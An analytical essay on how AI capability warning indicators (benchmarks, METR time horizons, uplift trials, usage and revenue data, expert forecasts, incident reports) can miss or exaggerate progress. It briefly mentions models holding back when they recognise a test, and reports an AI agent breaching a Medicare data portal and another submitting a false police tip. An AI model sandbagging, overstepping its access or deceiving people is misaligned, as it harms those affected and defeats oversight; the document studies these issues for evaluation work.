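A larger study relied on maintainers' judgment instead of the researchers' own. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, without knowing who or what had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided every AI result by 68% to allow for inconsistent reviewing. A model whose changes they approved 34% of the time would score 50%.

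On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, while others broke other parts of the program or did not solve the problem.

The study supports a narrower conclusion than "benchmarks exaggerate". Each agent had one attempt, while a human developer would revise the work after comments, and METR does not claim that the models lack the ability to pass review. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The evidence that the gap between automatic scores and approval rates is widening is weak. Automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval rates, but the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when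 METR counted only models that led the field at release. Evaluators could subtract a constant gap, but they do not know whether the gap is constant.

Whether lenient scoring causes a false alarm also depends on what the indicator is for. It does if the indicator is used to estimate how much of a company's programming AI could take over. But if it is used to judge whether a model can write software that breaks into a network, documentation and formatting are irrelevant, and a program that works once may be enough. An automatic test of whether the attack succeeds could then be the better measure. Evaluators should decide which kinds of quality the danger requires before they correct a score for poor quality.

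Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. To look for this error, METR had its maintainers review 31 changes that the tests had rejected, and they found valid work on only one of 27 problems. This result is reassuring about three projects, but the sample is small.

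### Errors that hide what a model can do

Strict scoring leads to misses, and so does weak elicitation, which means failing to get a model to do its best. METR tries to reduce weak elicitation by choosing an agent's tools and settings on a small practice set of tasks, then testing it on a separate set. It also checks whether the model hit its token limit before finishing. These checks can't prove that no better setup exists, and a model that recognizes a test may hold back under any setup. Weak elicitation becomes visible when someone else tries different tools and the score jumps.

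A benchmark also underestimates models that approach its ceiling. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In May, METR added a warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

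The curve shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose one model has a horizon of 20 hours and another of 60, *s* is 1, and the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours each. The weaker model would complete about 22 of them and the stronger about 27. A threefold difference in horizon therefore changes the result by only five tasks, about twice the variation to expect from luck. If the alarm level were 60 hours, the indicator could easily fail to trigger for a model that had passed that level.

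Seeing the answers in advance, by contrast, inflates scores and leads to false alarms. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful, partly because models had seen some of its problems in training. Agents can also look up answers during a test. In the 18-task test, the agent found the human solution online several times, and METR threw out those attempts. METR keeps about 85% of its time-horizon tasks private, which makes them harder to see in advance. It also allows a comparison, because a model that does much better on the public tasks than on the private ones has probably seen the public ones.

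Time horizons also depend on accurate estimates of how long tasks take humans. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data by a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler, found that an error in these times as large as the usual difference between one skilled person and another would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR now estimates, an alarm level set in hours could therefore trigger a little over four months early or late, even though the trend is sound.

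Equal steps on the scale may not be equal gains in ability either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible model to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extrapolates the early growth would be relying partly on progress through the easier range.

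### Fast progress on work that a computer can check

METR's November 2026 update addressed both the ceiling and the scoring by adding much longer tasks and some that need human judges. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on tasks with checkable answers were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Results were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

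Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and is easiest when a computer can check them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found faster improvement in programming and mathematics and warned that it may not extend to work that is harder to check. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks a computer can check, because they are easier to score. A benchmark can therefore overrepresent the tasks on which AI improves fastest.

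How much this matters in practice is disputed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that its models do worse on tasks its own employees assign than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor Ramez Naam calculated that, at 80% success, time horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than the one inside Google. These ratios probably overstate the error. Naam converted scores on a composite of many benchmarks into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements for each model, and the conversion adds error. Employees may also give an AI tasks that nobody could complete. Even a gap a third as large would matter to someone using time horizons to judge when AI will take over AI research.

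The new judgment tasks aren't yet a substitute indicator. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that there are few of them, and that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates. A small set of tasks with human judges measures ability only coarsely, so a model could go from below the threshold to well above it between two rounds of testing.

The benchmark entry, with these conditions filled in, looks like this:

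| Condition | If false, tends toward | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks represent real work | False alarm about usefulness; miss if the dangerous skill is not among the tasks | The same model does worse on work that people actually assign |
| Automatic scoring captures quality | False alarm if lenient, miss if strict | Human reviewers disagree with the score |
| The model did its best | Miss | New tools or prompts raise the score sharply |
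| Answers were not in the training data | False alarm | Higher scores on public tasks than on private ones |
| Scores are not near the ceiling | Miss | Confidence intervals widen and strong models look alike |
| Human times are right (time horizons only) | Either | Analysts get different horizons from the same attempts |

METR's time-horizon measurements are fairly current. Testing a model takes at least one to two weeks, and horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks at the current doubling time. But METR publishes horizons only for public models and skips some of those, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as of mid-2026.

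### What an uplift trial needs

An uplift trial avoids several of these problems because people work with the model themselves, but its result depends on how they behave. Participants must follow their group assignments, the control group must be able and willing to work without AI, the AI group must know how to use it, and the trial needs enough participants or tasks to detect an effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines. Among the threats it describes are control participants who use AI without permission, colleagues who pass help from one group to the other, and companies that update the model during the trial. It recommends monitoring compliance, fixing the model version, and randomizing whole teams when their members influence one another.

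Unauthorized use shrinks the result in a simple way. If AI helps everyone who uses it equally, then

measured difference = true difference × (share of the AI group using AI − share of the control group using AI)

Suppose AI saves 30% of working time, and 90% of the AI group uses it, but so does 40% of the control group. The trial would report a saving of 15%. Evaluators who know both usage rates can divide the reported saving by the difference between the rates, 0.5, to recover the 30%. If the control group hides its use, they can't make this correction, and the trial misses half the saving.

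Trials can also miss a real benefit when participants are new to AI. Someone who has never used an AI agent may gain little from it in a trial of a few hours, while a practiced user gains a great deal. The guidelines ask researchers to state whether their findings apply to people new to AI or to experienced users. This is equally important in trials that test whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. For a warning indicator, the relevant users are those who could cause the harm, and they may have had months to practice. Recruiting AI enthusiasts to study ordinary workers would instead overstate the benefit.

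### When people refuse to work without AI

METR started a second developer trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and collected more than 800 tasks. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). New recruits took an estimated 4% less time (confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more). But METR concluded that the trial gave an unreliable signal, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI.

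Developers' refusal to work without AI affected the trial in three ways. Some would not join. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Some also left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to work without AI, and one developer completed none of these tasks. One participant described avoiding problems that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably contributed too.

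Randomization cannot correct for any of this, because it balances only the tasks that enter the trial, and the tasks where AI would have helped most never entered. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken, which biased the estimates in the same direction.

The error is likely to grow as AI gets better. Suppose half of a developer's tasks gain little from AI, saving 10% of the time, and the other half gain much more. All tasks take equally long without AI. As AI improves, developers become less willing to risk doing the high-gain tasks by hand, and they withhold more of them:

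| AI at the time | Time saved on high-gain tasks | Share of those tasks withheld | True average saving | Saving the trial reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Better | 60% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Strong | 80% | 80% | 45% | 22% |

The reported saving falls from the second row to the third while the true saving rises. An alarm set at 30% would never go off, and someone who saw only the trend might conclude that AI had stopped helping. The shares in the table are invented, and METR thinks that withholding affected a minority of developers and tasks in its trial. But a warning indicator most needs to include the gains of the most enthusiastic users.

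Ordinary signs of quality would not reveal the problem. The second trial had more than three times as many tasks as the first, so a reviewer who judged trials by size would have trusted it more. Refusals, withheld tasks and unfinished work are better signs, and METR learned of them largely by asking participants. Every report of an uplift trial should include figures for all three in each group.

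### Sample size and the standard of proof

A trial with too few participants gives an imprecise result, and whether evaluators then miss a real effect depends on how they use that result. The guidelines for AI trials recommend a significance level of 0.5% for new causal claims, instead of the usual 5%. This is a sensible way to protect science from false findings, but it makes a trial worse as a warning indicator because more real effects are missed. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a given effect at the 5% level has only about a 50% chance at 0.5%, and it would need about 70% more participants to get back to 80%.

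An evaluator can reverse the burden of proof by asking whether the trial rules out a dangerous effect. Suppose the alarm level is a 30% saving in working time. The best estimate for METR's returning developers is 18%, but the confidence interval extends to 38%, so the trial does not rule out a saving above the alarm level. The evaluator would treat this result as a possible alarm and investigate, and a small trial would cause false alarms instead of misses. The rule fits the guidelines' preference for reporting effect sizes with confidence intervals. It does not correct for withheld tasks, which shift the whole interval.

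| Condition | If false, tends toward | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Participants follow their assignment | Miss | Usage logs show AI use in the control group |
| The control group can work without AI | Miss, increasingly as AI improves | Refusals, withheld tasks, more unfinished work without AI |
| Users know how to use the tool | Miss if they are novices, false alarm if they are more skilled than the people of concern | Gains increase as participants practice |
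| The sample is large enough | Miss if evaluators demand proof of an effect, false alarm if they demand proof of safety | Wide confidence intervals |

Trials also go out of date much faster than benchmarks. When the second developer trial began, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, then new, at a little over two hours. By the time the trial's results came out in early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The results therefore described tools that newer models had already surpassed.

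### Trials without an AI-free group

METR considered several fixes. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade people to comply. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI would stop them from choosing which tasks to withhold, but even more developers would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. Giving everyone the same task would remove the choice of tasks.

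In November 2026 METR tried the last of these, and also changed the design so that nobody had to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes the pilot, in which researchers had eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning a model (training an existing model further) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

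That number compares two AI models and doesn't directly measure how much either helps compared with no AI. The two measures are easy to confuse, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that organizations already use "uplift" in conflicting senses, including for the improvement from one model version to the next. Evaluators could multiply a series of such comparisons to track the total gain, but the errors would compound. Three steps estimated at 1.8 each give a total of 5.8, but the true total would be 3.4 if each step were really 1.5, or 9.3 if each were 2.1. The series also has to start with a comparison against people working without AI, and refusals spoiled METR's attempt to update that comparison.

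The fixed task solved METR's control group problem, but it also made the trial more like METR's benchmark. The organizers choose the work, and they can score it automatically because a faster program is easy to measure. If AI improves fastest on work of that kind, the pilot and a programming benchmark will both give results that are too high for research that depends on judgment.

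## What usage data, expert judgment and incident reports assume

In METR's fixed-task pilot, the organizers chose both the work and the way to score it. Usage data, expert judgment and incident reports need no test designer, because people use AI for their own work, experts judge from the evidence that reaches them, and incidents happen whether or not anyone is measuring. These three methods therefore avoid several of the conditions that benchmarks and uplift trials must meet, but they add others about how people adopt AI, count its effects and report its failures.

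### Usage data follow adoption

The share of work that people do with AI depends on more than what AI can do:

share of work done with AI = share AI could do × share of workers with access × share of possible tasks they hand over

Suppose a model can do 60% of the tasks in an occupation, 20% of the workers have access to it, and they hand over half of what it could do. AI then does 6% of the work. If the next model can do 90% of the tasks and nothing else changes, the share rises to 9%. An indicator set to trigger at 30% would not trigger for either model. When adoption lags behind ability, indicators based on usage data tend to give false negatives. Actual usage was still low at the end of 2025, when 5.7% of work tasks were done with AI help, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

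A developer's usage index is also limited to that company's customers. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, call such data "platform-specific and adoption-dependent". If a firm moves its programmers from Claude to a rival model, Anthropic's index shows a fall in use, though the programmers may be using AI more than before. No company's index includes people who run downloaded models on their own computers, as criminals have an obvious reason to do.

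Official business surveys cover AI from every supplier, and the US Census Bureau asks businesses about their use every two weeks. But these surveys usually count firms, so a company where one person drafts letters with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its accounts department. Once nearly every firm reports using AI, the adoption rate can hardly rise, even if firms hand over much more work to it. The rate also depends on the question's wording. A question about using AI "to produce goods or services" leaves out a bakery that uses it only for marketing, so a broader question would raise the rate even if no firm changed how it used AI.

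### How an accounting convention moved OpenAI's revenue by $20 billion

Reported revenue can depend on how it is counted, though it seems more solid than a survey answer because customers have to pay. In early September 2026, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) put OpenAI on track for more than $40 billion in annualized revenue and Anthropic for more than $65 billion. At the end of the month, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI was nearing $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the figure at $50 billion. The higher number came from an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue for investors who wanted to compare it with Anthropic's.

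Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer pays a provider $100 for Anthropic's AI, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* puts at 20% for sales through Microsoft's Azure. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, under which the treatment depends on who controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product.

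If the whole $20 billion difference came from sales on those terms, customers were spending $25 billion a year through partners, and OpenAI counted $5 billion of it. A customer who moved a $100 contract from OpenAI to Azure would lower OpenAI's revenue by $80 without using AI any less.

The convention matters even more for growth than for the total. Comparing the early September figure with the one from the end of the month would have shown growth of about 75% in under four weeks, while OpenAI's usual method gives about 25%. An alarm set at 50% growth would have gone off because of an accounting choice.

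Annualized revenue is also a projection. According to The Decoder, both companies multiply four weeks of revenue by 13, and Anthropic adds twelve times its monthly subscriptions. A single large order in those four weeks therefore counts 13 times.

Revenue can mislead about AI capability even when every developer counts it the same way. OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and customers who had not raised their spending. Such a stall reflects the market for one company's products, and AI in general may be improving as fast as ever. Adding up revenue across all developers removes the effect of customers switching between them, but only if the figures are first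 converted to one accounting method. A source told Axios that Anthropic's $65 billion in revenue would be 6% to 10% lower under OpenAI's method, a difference of $4 billion to $6.5 billion.

### From eight times more code to faster research

Developers' internal records are the most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code, so here too the number depends on what people count.

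Anthropic warns that eight times the code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, asked how much of an overstatement it would have to be. Kwa estimated "researcher uplift", the factor by which every researcher would have to speed up, in all activities, to match what AI contributes. The simplest version of the calculation treats research output as a product of code and everything else a researcher does:

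output = codeᵝ × other work¹⁻ᵝ

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor *M* and other work stays the same, then

researcher uplift = *M*ᵝ

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between code and other work. In practice, researchers might be unable to use much extra code without more ideas and analysis, or they might be able to replace careful thought with many quick experiments. Kwa tried a range of assumptions and found that the eightfold rise in code kept the estimate near 2.8. If the two kinds of work are hard to substitute, researchers must have become about 23 times faster at coding and cut their coding time to 17% of the total, which gives an uplift of 2.75. If they are easy to substitute, researchers are only about five times faster but spend 83% of their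 time coding, which gives an uplift of 2.9. Kwa also tried a model in which AI helps less with important code, which lowered the range to 2.3–2.7.

The result is less robust to the two numbers that go in. Kwa fixed β at 0.5, roughly the median of what colleagues thought reasonable, and noted that a more thorough analysis should vary it. Since the cube root of 8 is 2, the uplift falls to exactly two if researchers spent only a third of their time coding. The other input is how much of the additional code is worth as much as the old code. AI may use more lines to do the same thing, and people may ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write. Applying the simple formula to smaller increases gives:

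| Increase in code of the old quality | Uplift if coding took half of researchers' time | Uplift if it took a third |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 4.4 times | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.4 |

The middle row allows for more verbose code. In METR's first developer trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use it (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). The last row is close to a guess by Nate Rush, a METR colleague who commented on Kwa's draft, that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of it might have very little value. Rush also objected to drawing so large a conclusion from a single metric.

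Kwa answers the objection about code length well. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and then rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times within two quarters. The newer models were not much wordier, so most of the later rise must have another cause. The objection about low-value code is harder to answer. Anthropic's examples include exploratory tools and long-postponed cleanup that nobody would otherwise have done, and its engineers now merge code faster than people can review it. An uplift above two is plausible, but the code count alone does not establish it. The count could also understate the gain, because the formula counts only AI's help with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times faster, the first estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2.

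Anthropic's staff survey is a possible independent check. In March 2026, 130 employees from its research teams compared their output using its newest model with what they would have produced without AI, and the median estimate was four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

Even an agreed estimate of researcher uplift might not set off an alarm. Anthropic stated in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress, which is compatible with Kwa's estimate because progress also depends on computing power. Under one rule of thumb that Kwa cites, overall speed-up equals researcher uplift to the power 0.55, multiplied by growth in computing to the power 0.45. With computing held constant, a researcher uplift of 2.8 speeds up progress by only 1.8 times, and doubling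 the pace takes an uplift of 3.5. Anyone who sets an alarm level at "two times" therefore has to state whether it refers to researcher uplift or overall progress.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures and recommend reading them together, which would reduce the dependence on one count. The measures include how researchers divide their time, how many people a developer employs for research and how it distributes its computing power. Records of researchers' time would bear directly on Kwa's argument, since different assumptions about substitution imply that coding now takes anything from a sixth of the working day to most of it.

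### Exposure measures that language models label

Governments and international bodies also use measures of "job exposure", which estimate how much of each occupation AI could do. Researchers divide occupations into tasks and ask whether AI could cut the time each task takes by at least half. The standard US database has almost 19,000 combinations of occupation and task, so researchers often use a language model to make these judgments.

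Mouchel and colleagues tested how stable such answers are. Changing only the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, changed more than 20% of the labels. When they gave the models relevant news reports, research abstracts and descriptions of each occupation, disagreement fell below 1.6%. When labels made with and without this evidence differed, human and AI judges preferred the ones made with it more than 72% of the time.

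When given no evidence, the models tended to assign exposure scores well above the use seen in conversations with Claude. Mouchel and colleagues treat closeness to observed use as a sign that a measure is realistic. This is a doubtful standard for a warning indicator, because usage lags behind ability. An exposure measure is useful mainly because it could rise before usage does, and one tuned to match current use would lag too.

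Having a language model do the labeling creates another weakness. The model's training ends before the newest systems exist, so it may judge tasks by what older AI could do, which makes a missed warning more likely. Its general bias in favor of AI makes a false alarm more likely. A table of scores shows neither error. Developers' internal measures can have the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding work rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, but another copy of Claude decided which sessions had succeeded.

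| Condition | If false, tends toward | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| People adopt AI soon after it becomes capable | Miss | Benchmark scores rise while use stays flat |
| The users counted include the people of concern | Miss | Different developers' data disagree; use of downloaded models is unknown |
| The counting rule stays the same | Either | Totals jump without a matching change in customers' spending |
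| More output means more value | False alarm | Review backlogs, defects, and projects nobody would have started before |
| Language models label tasks correctly | Either | Labels change when researchers rerun the same question |

A developer can read its own logs the same day, but outsiders must wait for it to publish usage data. Surveys and revenue figures follow within weeks or months. The longer delay is usually between a model's release and when people decide to change how they work, and faster publication does not shorten it.

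### How the forecasts of 2025 turned out

Experts don't have to wait for adoption, so a panel could warn of a development before any other method detects it, provided that the panel's members expect it. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with earlier forecasts, including those from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which he had joined in August 2025.

Most forecasts were too low. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected too little. Todd's examples include:

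| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
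| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The revenue forecast would have been too low under either accounting method. Counting Anthropic's sales as OpenAI does would reduce the total by at most $6.5 billion.

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in about 2054. On a looser question, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the list, with a computer-checked proof, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Todd had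 put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

These results suggest that expert panels tend toward misses, but the evidence is weaker than it would be if the questions were independent. If AI progress as a whole speeds up, nearly every forecast made beforehand will be too low for the same reason. Todd's list is therefore closer to one test of whether forecasters foresaw the acceleration than to a dozen separate tests. Todd's own forecasts were wrong mainly because Todd was unsure whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and so often chose a number halfway between the faster and slower trends. Progress stayed on the faster one.

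Other evaluations have found forecasts more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined another survey, which asked forecasters to predict benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters were also close on a benchmark of AI research engineering. They were furthest off on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where their median was 20 points too low. The survey's good average accuracy would therefore have been of little help to someone using it to warn of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

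Some forecasters have instead expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI very rapidly taking over AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of its creators, checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Todd judges that company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, though closer than anyone else, and suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

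Long experience in a field did not always make forecasts more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 participants made in 2022 on 38 questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

Question wording can also distort an expert indicator. The panel's organizers once asked members what share of their fellow panelists would later pick a given scenario as the best match for AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the organizers first reported as the probability of that scenario and corrected after readers objected. Someone comparing that number with a probability estimate from another survey would have seen a difference caused only by the question.

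### Whether experts bring separate information

An expert panel protects against a benchmark's errors only if its members know something the benchmark does not reveal. The questions in these surveys suggest that panelists' knowledge overlaps a good deal with benchmark results. Panelists have forecast scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about progress on METR's time horizon in its eighth survey. Forecasters may also use such measurements as inputs. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when AI would replace human programmers at a leading developer. Any error in METR's human completion times would therefore have affected the forecast as well.

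A simple model shows how quickly this overlap removes the benefit. Suppose an expert gives weight *w* to the benchmark and 1 − *w* to separate evidence that is equally reliable and has unrelated errors. The correlation between the expert's error and the benchmark's is then

*w* ÷ √[*w*² + (1 − *w*)²]

If an expert relies on the benchmark for 20% of a judgment, the expert's errors have a correlation of 0.24 with the benchmark's errors. The correlation rises to 0.71 at 50% and 0.97 at 80%, where the expert adds almost no independent evidence.

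Adding experts to a panel averages out their individual errors but not the errors they share. If every pair of experts in a panel of *n* has errors correlated at *ρ*, their average is only as accurate as the average of *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*] independent experts. For 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

Nobody has published the weight that AI experts give to benchmarks, but organizers could estimate it by comparing each month's forecasts with the dates of major benchmark results. If forecasts change mostly after those dates, the experts are relying heavily on benchmarks. Organizers could also measure the weight directly by asking experts what they would have forecast if a recent score had been half as high. And they could recruit people whose evidence comes from other sources, such as network defenders who see real attacks or biologists who train novices in a laboratory.

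Company leaders' accuracy may come from seeing unreleased models and internal usage records that most panelists do not. They also profit when people believe that AI is advancing quickly, so the organizers would have to weigh the leaders' knowledge against this conflict of interest.

| Condition | If false, tends toward | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have evidence beyond published benchmarks | Miss when the benchmarks miss, false alarm when they do | Forecasts move mainly after benchmark results |
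| Experts expect the current pace to continue or increase, if it will | Miss | Resolved forecasts err in the same direction |
| The choice of experts does not decide the answer | Either | Panels with different members give different medians |
| Respondents and readers understand the question alike | Either | Organizers have to reword their results |

Even a monthly panel can be slow to update, since this one repeated its question about 2040 only after about a year. A forecast can be the earliest warning, but its errors become visible only on the forecast date.

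### What a count of incidents measures

Incident reports begin with events that someone has actually seen. The number that reaches a database depends on several other things:

reports = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms noticed as AI's × share of those reported

Incident counts can be misleading in either direction, and they are nearly impossible to interpret without a figure for total use. If a product becomes half as dangerous per use, three times as many people use it, and news coverage doubles the share of harms that people report, the count triples although the product has become safer per use. If use stays constant but people lose interest and the share of harms they report drops to a third, the count falls by a third even when the danger per use doubles.

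In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested how much a public database can reveal. They sorted AI incidents into a six-phase life cycle based on the phases of an epidemic. Self-driving cars were a useful test case because California requires companies to report to its Department of Motor Vehicles. The researchers inferred the phases separately from the public AI Incident Database and from these mandatory reports, then compared the results.

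They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sources agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa was 0.062. If all six phases were equally common, that would correspond to about 22% agreement, compared with 17% by chance. Someone who relied on the public database would have learned almost nothing about which phase the mandatory reports indicated.

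The test covered only one technology in one state. Self-driving cars are also well suited to a public database, because their crashes happen on public roads and attract reporters. Fraud or a quiet intrusion into a computer network would be harder to notice. Experts who read the self-driving data found boundaries between periods that the statistical method had missed, so the records contained some information that counting could not reveal. But using expert judgment adds the experts' own assumptions to the indicator.

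The researchers also examined deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings of people, for which there is no mandatory record. They found a single lasting change, in March 2022, after which the measured risk stayed above its earlier level for 43 months. They point out that even a clear result like this leads to no action unless some institution is responsible for responding.

### Months between an event and its report

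Two cases from 2026 show how long an incident can remain unknown to the people it affects. In June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but OpenAI did not tell the government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

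Time horizons currently grow by about 80% in three months. By the time the Australian government heard about the breach, the leading models could probably do considerably longer tasks than the agent that caused it.

The delays can arise in different places, and the remedies differ. In Philadelphia, the police already had the evidence, a false tip marked as spam, but no reason to think that an AI had sent it. Better reporting laws do not help until someone recognizes the event. To make that possible, developers have to search their own logs, or their agents have to identify themselves to the websites they use. Once a developer knows about the event, a legal deadline can shorten the delay in reporting.

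Public incident collections probably contain a small part of what developers know. Mills reported in September that leading laboratories were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which AI took steps that reasonable researchers would call problematic. The corpus behind *RiskLens* holds about 2,000. The two numbers count different things, since many problematic steps harm nobody, but early warning needs records of near-misses. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of cases in which AI systems subvert human control, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Companies would then have less commercial reason to stay silent.

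### Why incidents are worth the wait

Incidents provide evidence about AI without an evaluator choosing the tasks, writing the prompts or setting the scoring rule. When a criminal uses AI to break into a hospital's network, the criminal does the elicitation, with whatever tools and patience the crime requires, so weak prompting by an evaluation team cannot hide the event. Because the break-in is not a test, it can expose a model that behaves well only when it recognizes one. Incidents can also reveal a danger that nobody had thought to measure.

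Whoever collects the reports still decides what counts as an incident, and a new kind of harm may be missed if the form has no category for it. But that mistake happens after the event, and investigators can return to the original record, whereas a benchmark with the wrong tasks leaves no record of the skill it failed to test.

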